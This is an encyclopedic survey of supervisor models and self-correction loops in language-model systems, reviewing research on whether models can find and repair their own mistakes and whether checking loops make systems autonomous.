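# Supervisor models, self-correction and autonomy in language-model systems

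## The checking loop and the claim about autonomy

A supervisor model is a language model that checks the work of another language model, the producer, and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Developers usually run the two in a loop, with the producer revising its work until the supervisor accepts it or they reach a set number of rounds. One model can also do both jobs, writing an answer and then reviewing it. Researchers call the practice self-correction. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use the term for any method in which language models refine a language model's answer while the system is in use, with or without outside tools. Programming assistants now offer such loops as a standard feature. Some engineers and researchers go further and claim that feedback between models makes a system autonomous.

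### Models, sampling and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Given a piece of text, it computes the probability that each possible token (a word or part of a word) comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) write the whole answer z as a sample from a distribution p(z | v), where v is the input. Because every token is drawn at random, the same request can produce a correct program on one try and a faulty one on the next. Even if a user sets the randomness to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, the answers may still differ, because servers do the arithmetic slightly differently depending on how many requests they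 handle together.

A revised answer is another sample from the same network, drawn from p(z′ | v, z, x) because the input now also includes the first answer z and the feedback x. If the second answer is better, either the added text helped or the sample was better by chance. To separate these explanations, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repaired programs with an equal number of fresh ones from the same model.

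A model by itself produces text and stops. To let it act, developers put it inside a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that supplies the control loop, runs the tools and manages the turns. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or run a program. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes its next request. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) says programmers use "agent" to mean something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left it out because in some systems another model does. An agent in this sense needs no supervisor, since the tools already return information about what its actions did.

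### The parts of the loop

Suppose a person asks a model for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses this task as an illustration, with a first draft that is correct but slow. In our example, the first draft is wrong because it adds up `range(n)`, which counts from 0 to n − 1 and so leaves out n. For n = 5, the function returns 10 instead of 15.

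| Part | What enters | What leaves | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | The request | A draft | A function that adds up `range(n)` |
| Check | The request and the draft, sometimes with outside evidence | A verdict or a score | Fail |
| Feedback | The request, the draft and the verdict | An explanation of the fault | The count stops one short; use `range(n + 1)` |
| Revision | The request, the draft and the feedback | A new draft | A function that adds up `range(n + 1)` |
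| Stopping rule | The latest verdict or score, and the number of rounds so far | A decision to return the draft or go round again | Return the draft once the check passes it |

A checker that gives only a verdict or a score is called a verifier, and it may be a model or an ordinary program. A critic is a checker that describes in words what is wrong. Many systems get both the verdict and the description from a single request to one model. Olausson and colleagues separate the two steps because the error message from a failed program usually gives little information about how to fix it. In their design, one model turns the message into an explanation, and the model that wrote the program uses that explanation to fix it. Other systems skip the explanation and just request a better answer, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement.

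What the feedback contains makes a difference to the revision. Madaan and colleagues prompt for feedback that names a concrete change and points to the passage that needs it. "Use `range(n + 1)`" would qualify, and "improve the code" would not. Their revision step also receives the whole history. If x is the request, y₀, y₁ and so on are the drafts, and fb₀, fb₁ and so on are the comments, then the next draft is

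yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ),

where M is the model, p is the instruction to revise, and the double bars mean that the software joins the pieces into one long input. The purpose is to keep the model from repeating a mistake that an earlier comment has already pointed out.

Stopping rules vary a good deal. *Self-Refine* allows at most four rounds and returns the last draft. Hammar and colleagues treat the choice as a problem of cost. In their loop every draft receives a score x between 0 and 1, the system keeps the best draft so far, and each further round costs an amount c. The best policy stops as soon as

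g(x) ≥ −c + E[V(x′)],

that is, when the worth g(x) of the draft in hand is at least the expected value V of carrying on from the next score x′, less the price of the round. They fitted the model to data from three commercial language models, each of which spent ten rounds on 50 programming tasks, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four. Keeping the best draft means that the recorded score can never fall. It protects the quality of the work only so far as the score measures that quality, and in this experiment the score came from running the code.

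### Three ways to check the function

In the simplest version, the model that wrote the function rereads it. *Self-Refine* works this way, using one network with three prompts, for writing, commenting and revising. The checker has the request, the code and whatever the network learned in training, but not the result of running the code, so it must work out from the text what the function returns for n = 5. A second reading may well catch the wrong endpoint if it arose by chance in sampling, but if the network tends to get the endpoint of `range` wrong, the same tendency affects the review.

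A second model may have been trained differently and so may not share the producer's habits, but it has no more information about this particular function than the producer had. The sample code in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) shows such a loop in a few dozen lines. One prompt is for writing a program and another is for judging its correctness, speed and style. The loop repeats until the program passes. It runs no tests and has no maximum number of rounds, and the instructions allow a pass only when the evaluator has no further suggestions. The worked example is a stack, a store of items that returns the last one added. The evaluator judges the first draft's algorithm correct but still requests changes, including documentation and some handling of invalid input. The revised stack accepts only integers, although the request did not include that restriction.

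"Second model" can also mean the same network with a different input, such as the reviewer with a fresh context that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends. The reviewer's context leaves out the producer's reasoning, so the reviewer is less likely to follow it.

In the last version, the harness tests the function by calling it with n = 5, compares the result with 15 and reports that it got 10. This report is an external signal, meaning information about the answer's correctness that comes from outside the models, and nobody has to reason about `range` to obtain it. But a test covers only the cases that its writer thought of. If the only test were n = 0, the faulty function would pass, because a correct function also returns 0. The test also needs an expected result, and here a person who knew what the function was for supplied the 15.

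Products mix these arrangements. In Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, a user can type the command /goal followed by a condition such as "all tests pass". Each time the producer finishes a turn, a smaller model, the evaluator, receives the condition and the conversation so far, and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the producer starts another turn with the evaluator's reason as guidance. The evaluator does not run commands or open files, so it sees test results in the conversation only if the producer has run the tests. Otherwise, it has only the producer's account of its own work.

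### Where the claim comes from

The strongest form of the claim is that two models that correct each other can carry a task through to the end without human help. According to this argument, a single model only answers when asked, so a person has to read the answer, notice what is wrong and ask again, but a second model can take over that person's part.

This claim has no single canonical source. The premise about single models appears in *AppCopilot* (2025), a paper on mobile phone agents. It describes the core of a language model as a passive system and autonomy as the product of a closed loop of modules around it. It lists modules for planning, tool use, memory and role-playing, but no supervisor.

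Much of the early excitement came from Auto-GPT, a program that Toran Bruce Richards released in 2023 to make GPT-4 work through many steps toward a goal. According to Fast Company, Richards had found that existing models could not refine their approach on their own in response to feedback. In a post of 1 April 2023 that Gizmodo reproduced, he announced that Auto-GPT could now run the code it wrote, and that this let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The feedback in that announcement comes from running code, not from a second model. Fast Company considered the agents of the time mainly experimental, with serious limitations.

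The clearest example of the two-model form is *CAMEL*, published the same year by Li, Hammoud and colleagues. It asked whether an autonomous agent could replace the person who steers a chatbot through a task. A human supplies an idea, such as a program for trading stocks, and picks two roles. One model, the "AI user", then gives instructions as a stock trader, and another, the "AI assistant", carries them out as a programmer, until the AI user decides that the task is done. Human judges and GPT-4 both rated the results above single answers from GPT-3.5. In early trials the models swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other and exchanged messages endlessly, so the researchers wrote prompts that forbade such behaviour. The AI user mostly directs the work. An optional critic, either a model or a human, can comment on proposals. *Reflexion* (2023) gave checking a larger role, with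 one model to act, another to score the result and a third to write lessons for the next attempt.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, popularized the producer-evaluator pattern under the name "evaluator-optimizer". But the guide is awkward support for the strong claim, because it classes the evaluator-optimizer as a workflow, in which the developers' code fixes the order of steps, rather than an agent, in which the model directs its own steps. The feedback Schluntz and Zhang call crucial for agents is "ground truth" from the environment, such as the results of running code.

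Versions of the claim from 2026 are more ambitious. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-critique and feedback from verifiers as the foundation for autonomous self-improvement, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that sustained autonomy requires less dependence on human judgement and more automated feedback. In March an engineer at Anthropic described a system of three agents that plan, build and evaluate whole applications. It built a working but limited music production program from a one-sentence request in about four hours, at a cost of $124. The evaluator operated the application through a browser and sent back lists of missing features. The engineer had earlier spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with and rewriting its instructions to make its grading useful.

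### Two questions in one claim

The claim that the checking loop makes a system autonomous can mean two things. It can mean that the loop lets the system work for longer without a person, or that it makes the system self-governing, so that it acts on goals and standards that are in some sense its own.

The first question concerns operational autonomy, or how independently an agent acts without human intervention, which is how *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the word "autonomy". *Loop engineering* describes degrees of this autonomy by what the user hands over: first the check, then the stopping condition, then the trigger that starts the work, and finally the prompt. Even when the user has handed over all four, a person has set up the routine and decided what counts as done. Willison says that AI agents, unlike people, can neither form their own goals nor answer for the result.

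A supervisor can increase one kind of autonomy while reducing the other. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), a Creator agent proposes equations for how materials behave and an Inspector agent checks them against physical laws. The two agents alternate in an order the designers fixed in advance. The designers thought it unsafe to let the Creator decide whether its work needed inspection, because even Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid equations in about one in ten proposals when unchecked. Requiring inspection lets people rely on the pair for more, while leaving the Creator with one fewer decision to make.

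Both versions of the claim assume that the check improves the work. If the verdicts are bad, a system that runs all night only gets further from what its user wanted, and a standard has little effect if the check never catches a violation. Schluntz and Zhang say the pattern fits a task when a human's comments demonstrably improve the model's answers and a model can supply such comments. Kamoi and colleagues find that much of the research rests on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. In many experiments on reasoning, however, a model's review of its own answers did not improve them. The error in the little function looks easy to recognise, since anyone who adds the numbers from 1 to 5 gets 15, but a model that rereads its own code has to do that sum with the same network that wrote `range(n)`.

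## What happens when a model reviews its own answer

Three papers from 2023 suggested that models could easily improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20% across their tasks, although Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Output Critique* that the gains on mathematics were modest. Kim, Baldi and McAleer introduced RCI ("recursively criticizes and improves"), in which a model looks for problems in its answer and then answers again. RCI raised scores by about 7 points on school mathematics and about 15 on common-sense questions. *Reflexion* reported similar improvements on questions that require combining several facts. None of the three methods required retraining the model.

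In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that could correct its answer wouldn't give the correct one in the first place. They found that the gains from RCI and Reflexion depended on information that a real user would not have.

### Review with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues reran the published methods on three tests. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics word problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. From HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different places, they took the same 100 questions as *Reflexion* and had the models answer from memory. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote down what was wrong with it, then answered again with the review in its input. The researchers allowed at most two rounds of reviewing and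 answering again. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 answered a random 200 from each of the two larger tests.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers compared each answer with the true one, called an oracle label, and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. In the other, the model had no oracle labels and had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Huang and colleagues called this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model corrects itself without help from tools, people or other models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

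| Model and test | First answer | With oracle labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
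| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score rose with labels, but without them no score was higher after two rounds of review than before. Some of the losses were small. GPT-3.5 got about 16 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right, and its one-point drop on HotpotQA is a single question. But on CommonSenseQA it got about 460 fewer of the 1,221 questions right after one round of review, and Llama-2 did about as badly.

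Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often turned a right one wrong than a wrong one right. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The model correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it wrongly identified a mistake in the calculation and gave an incorrect total. Changes from right to wrong are more likely on CommonSenseQA, because its wrong options are usually related to the question, which gives a model plausible alternatives to switch to.

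They offer two explanations. The basic one is that the models cannot reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. The other concerns the prompt. If a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can produce for that prompt. A request for review adds text to the input, and the new answer has to suit the combined text. On a reasoning problem, the added text doesn't help the model solve it and may push the model away from a good answer. The instruction given to GPT-3.5 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems.

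A more neutral instruction did not remove the effect. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that told the model to assume its answer could be either correct or incorrect, and none raised a score above that of the first answer. The wording did affect the size of the loss, with Llama-2 scoring between 43.5 and 58.0 after one round on GSM8K. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) later tested five review instructions on 11 open-weight models, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forcefully an instruction told the model to switch, the more correct answers the model changed to wrong ones.

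### How the early gains came about

In the RCI experiments, the oracle label kept the loop from changing answers that were already right, so review could only raise the score. On a multiple-choice test, the label also lets guessing raise the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Suppose a program picked at random among the options not yet tried and stopped when the label showed that its pick was right. In two rounds it would find the answer to half the questions that GPT-3.5 had missed, raising the score from 75.8 to 87.9. GPT-3.5 with review and labels reached 89.7. GPT-4 with review and labels reached 85.5, below the 91 that random picking would have given. A rise of this size is therefore no evidence that the model understood what was wrong with its answer. Huang and colleagues add that someone who already has the true answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

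A poor first prompt can also inflate the gains reported for self-correction. In *Self-Refine*, the CommonGen-Hard task is to write coherent text that includes all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. *Self-Refine* reported that coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls to the model. They then added an instruction to the first prompt to use every concept, and the first draft alone scored 81.8%. Applying the original self-correction steps to these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. Those steps had mostly been supplying an instruction missing from the first prompt.

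### Three separate questions

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, published in 2024, found these faults in much of the literature. Part of the trouble, in their view, was that researchers asked whether models can correct themselves without saying which of three questions they meant:

1. Can a model improve on its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
2. Can it improve on its best possible first answer with the help of external information?
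3. Is the final answer better than what other methods would produce?

"Best possible" means that the first answer is produced with the same care as the revision, including a full statement of the task and any tools or training that the revision step can use. CommonGen-Hard with the vague prompt does not meet this condition. It could still count as evidence on the last question if the final text were compared with the output of other good methods.

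On the first question, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence of success in general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the model. The positive results they examined had used true answers or weak first prompts. *Reflexion* based its feedback on whether the answer exactly matched the true one. In *Self-Refine*, some worked examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, while the correction prompts were sound. Studies of harmful language often did not tell the model to avoid it in the first prompt, and then credited the review with removing it. On the second question, they found that correction works where reliable external feedback exists, and also after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. They left the last question open because few studies had compared self-correction with a strong alternative that used a similar amount of computation.

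They also made an exception for tasks in which checking is unusually easy. One example is naming some politicians born in New York. A method called chain-of-verification (CoVe) has the model check each name on its list with a separate question, which is simpler than the original request. Another example is writing a sentence that must contain five given words, since anyone can see whether the words are there. A third is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.

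Self-review does not always improve answers, even when they are easy to check. Huang and colleagues saw the score fall from 81.8 to 75.1 on CommonGen-Hard, a longer version of the word-inclusion task. In Wan and colleagues' experiments on the Game of 24, one round of Self-Refine raised GPT-4o from 17% to 34%, left o3-mini at 87%, and lowered DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, from 85% to 52%. A model may fail to carry out an easy check properly, or it may rewrite an answer that passed.

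### Newer models and checkable answers

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). They chose tasks where they thought review could help, and gave them to five newer models without tools or labels. Pooled across the models, accuracy or game score rose significantly on every benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after review.

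| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, short answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
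| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The large gains are in Boolean satisfiability. Each problem has a set of variables, which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false" is satisfied if at least one of its parts is true, and the solver has to choose values that satisfy every clause. One of the problems in the study has 19 variables and 40 clauses. Finding a solution may take a lot of search, but verifying one only requires checking each clause. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of the 234 problems on the first attempt and 219 after review. Averaged over the five models, review removed about two thirds of the errors.

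The results are more mixed on BBEH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. After review, all five models improved on the questions with short written answers. On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse, and Gemini Pro's gain of about one point was not statistically significant.

To find out why review helped more on some tasks than others, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each BBEH task from 1 to 100 for how easy an answer is to verify. Tasks with higher scores tended to gain more from review, averaged over models, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two orderings were identical). The correlation between gain and how much reasoning a task needs was 0.54. Film recommendation had the lowest verifiability score, 8, and lost 4.3 points through review. But the biggest gain, 16.2 points,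 was on logic puzzles that scored only 36, and a bracket-matching task with the highest score, 83, gained just 3.1. The researchers acknowledge that averaging over models makes a correlation look stronger. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with verifiability was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance.

The review prompts include instructions that the first prompts could have given, a problem similar to one that Huang and colleagues raised. Stav and colleagues checked that their review prompts gave away no answers and added no new information about the task. On BBEH, however, the first prompt instructed the model to act as a precise answering engine and return the exact answer in a fixed form, while only the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Some of the gain may therefore come from permission to reason at length. That would fit the small gains of Gemini Pro, which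 reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. On the satisfiability task, the first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies all clauses, while the second laid out a procedure for checking them one by one.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is a cleaner comparison in this respect because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models improved, two of them significantly. But four of the five started below 17% on multiple-choice questions with five options, where random guessing would score 20%. A model that starts below chance can improve by changing its answers at random.

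In the same study's word games, review sometimes helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after review, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first try. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its clues on review, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It was the only model that did worse after review in that game.

### Broader tests

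*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that they more or less can. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5 to 91.7 and on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 75.1 to 81.8. RCI barely changed either score and lowered the programming score by 5 points. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points without outside tools and raised it by 3 with them.

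The most striking gain was on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6 to 40.7. The initial score is suspiciously low. GPQA usually has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25, yet some capable models in the study scored under 10. The first answers probably had some problem beyond a lack of knowledge, perhaps their format, which a second pass could fix without any better reasoning. On GSM8K, a single prompt to reason step by step, with no review, scored 92.0, slightly above Self-Refine, but the same prompt lowered scores on MATH and programming.

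Zhang covered more models, 29, with 82 combinations of model and test. If the system always accepted the revised answer, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Some gains were very large, with Qwen3-Coder-30B rising from 56% to 84% on Corr2Cause and Llama-3.1-8B from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. But Tie and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 82% on GSM8K questions with no review. Llama's gain in Zhang's set-up therefore seems to be a partial recovery from an unusually poor first pass.

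Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to gain less from a separate review. Tie and colleagues found little change in DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, and suggest that such models do much of their checking before they answer. Wan and colleagues tested two reasoning models on five tasks: the Game of 24, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and two years of the AIME mathematics competition. One round of Self-Refine lowered average accuracy from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1.

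A different kind of second pass did better in the same experiments. In Wan and colleagues' method, Self-Thought, the model restates the problem as a template that lists the quantities, the constraints and the type of problem, then solves it again with the template in view, without criticising its first answer. Average accuracy rose from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. To test whether the template instructions simply make a better first prompt, the researchers also gave them at the start, with no separate template step. This did worse than the full method on the two AIME sets, but a single problem changes the score on each set by 3.3 points, so small differences mean little.

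### The same tokens spent on fresh attempts

A system that writes, reviews and rewrites produces several times as much text as one that answers once. Generating more text usually improves accuracy whatever the method, so a fair test has to let the alternative generate as much. The standard alternative is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from the model and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues called for this comparison in 2023, after finding that a debate between copies of a model did worse than a vote over an equal number of answers. Stav and colleagues did not include the comparison, and CorrectBench has no row for self-consistency. Wan and colleagues did compare Self-Thought with votes over three and five answers, matching the number of samples to the number of correction rounds, and Self-Thought generally did as well or better. But each correction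 round takes two calls to the model, so five rounds plus the initial answer take eleven calls, while the vote takes five.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) set up the comparison properly, though only for small models. It tested seven methods on open models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and a set of competition problems. Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven calls per question. The paper counted every token each method generated, including those in critiques that the user never sees. For the baseline, it drew 16 independent answers to each question and calculated how accurate a vote would be with each number of answers from one to 16. This gave a curve of accuracy against tokens generated, which the paper used to compare each method with voting at the same number of tokens.

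In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten of them the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but the method scored below voting in all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection.

To test judging on its own, one part of the experiment had the model write eight answers and pick the best, and Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common of the eight. At 1.5 billion parameters, the most common answer scored higher than the model's choice by 8.0 points on one test and 11.3 on the other. At 7 billion, the difference was only 2.0 and 1.3 points and could have been chance. So the ability to choose among finished answers improved with size, at least over this range. Rewriting did not catch up in the same way. At 7 billion parameters,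 Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always ran its three rounds still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting at equal compute. In its original form, Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged its answer right on every question, so the method looked efficient only because it never retried.

There is less evidence for larger models. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that a small Llama model gained almost nothing from self-refinement and that the strongest models had little left to gain on easy tests. Models in between improved, but the gains were small relative to the extra tokens used.

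Voting requires answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't work for essays. It is also awkward for satisfiability problems, because one formula may have many correct solutions. For these problems, the natural alternative to review is a second fresh attempt, with a few lines of code to keep whichever solution satisfies the formula. If a model's failures were independent from one attempt to the next, Stav and colleagues' scores imply that one extra attempt would take Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 94.1%, about the same as the 93.6% it reached by review. Mistral Large would reach 57.3%, compared with 65.0% by review. Fresh attempts would do somewhat worse than these estimates, because a model that fails on a hard formula is more likely to fail on it again. Review may therefore have done something that a retry would not, most clearly for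 Mistral, but measuring how much would require running the comparison.

### What "cannot self-correct" still means

Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning, and their paper's title ended with "yet". They allowed that a model may be better at judging its own style, or noticing that a reply is inappropriate, than at finding a mistake in an argument. The claim also covers only a separate review after the answer is finished. It does not rule out that a model catches slips while it is still working, or that further training could teach it to correct itself.

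*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the failure. The model produced its first answer from the question and its training, so adding that answer to the input provides no new evidence about the truth. Review without outside information should therefore leave the model as uncertain as before, and the second answer should be about as good as a fresh sample.

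They compared five models with paid, non-expert human annotators under the same instructions. On a multiple-choice mathematics test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the average human annotator both began at 83% correct. After seeing their own first answers again, the humans rose to 88% and Claude fell to 81.5%. The other four models changed by no more than about 1.5 points. When the task was to guess the 1-to-10 score that accompanied a film review, squared error grew by 5% to 29% across the five models, while the humans' error shrank by 18%. The humans had started with larger errors than any of the models, which left them more room to improve. The instructions also asked everyone to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may invite disagreement. With a neutral instruction, the models revised far less and lost less accuracy, but they still got worse. Tao and colleagues found the same pattern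 in the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

The theoretical argument explains the film ratings better than it explains satisfiability. A Boolean formula contains all the information needed to determine which assignments satisfy it, so a model that gets one wrong has not done enough working out, and a second pass gives it more steps to do so. The faulty `range(n)` function is similar. A model can find the error by writing out the sum for n = 5, but it does no new work on the question if it only rereads the code and judges whether it looks right.

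This suggests that a review by the same model has a fair chance of helping when the task comes with explicit conditions, the model can test them one by one in writing, and it keeps the first answer if they hold. Some arithmetic and logic puzzles may qualify, depending on the model. Yes-or-no questions about a passage mostly do not, judging from the 20 losses in Zhang's 28 cases, and neither do ratings and recommendations, where there is little to test. Review does not help with a fact that the model never learned because, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, internal feedback cannot identify information that is missing from the model.

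It is uncertain how far this holds for the best current systems. The newest commercial models named in these experiments, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, predate mid-2026, and Stav and colleagues expect that the patterns may change with later training.

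## Which step of self-correction fails, and what more rounds do

To correct an answer, a model has to notice that the answer is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. For the Python function that left out n, this means realising that 10 is the wrong total for the numbers from 1 to 5, tracing the error to `range(n)` and changing it to `range(n + 1)`. You can't tell from the accuracy after a review which step failed, so several researchers have tested the steps separately, usually by doing one of them for the model.

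### Finding a mistake and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and matching brackets. Human annotators marked the first step with a logical error, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators had no special expertise and almost always agreed with each other.

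Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct, while GPT-3.5 stayed below 15%. Asking about each step separately, with written reasoning, produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra question gives the model another chance to report an error.

To test repair without requiring the model to find the mistake, researchers gave PaLM 2 the mistake's true location. The software cut the solution just before the wrong step, had the model rewrite that step up to eight times until the result differed from the original, and let it finish the solution from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

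| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
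| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The model was about two to three times as likely to fix a wrong answer when it was given the mistake's location, so its inability to find mistakes was limiting its corrections. But "can correct them" overstates the results, since most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, and rewriting it from that step may change the answer. The figures for these losses are rough because most tasks had only 45 right answers.

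Tyen and colleagues also simulated locators of varying reliability. For most tasks, the gains outweighed the losses once the locator was right 60% to 70% of the time, which was above GPT-4's accuracy. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a mathematical solution even when given a reference solution.

### Later tests of the three abilities

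Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models, all of them old by now, on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li took each model's wrong answers and tested whether the model would call them wrong, whether it could repair them on request, and whether its own guess at where the error was helped.

| Model | Wrong first answers | Noticed | Repaired on request | Repaired with own location hint | Repaired within three rounds |
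|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong but repaired 29%. A model told to check its work may solve the problem again and replace a wrong answer without noticing the error. GPT-3.5's high detection score is less impressive than it looks because the test included only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. Li writes that hints about the error's location hurt all three models, but in the table DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 with the hints.

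DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's 5 repairs out of 30 are too few to establish that its rate is really lower.

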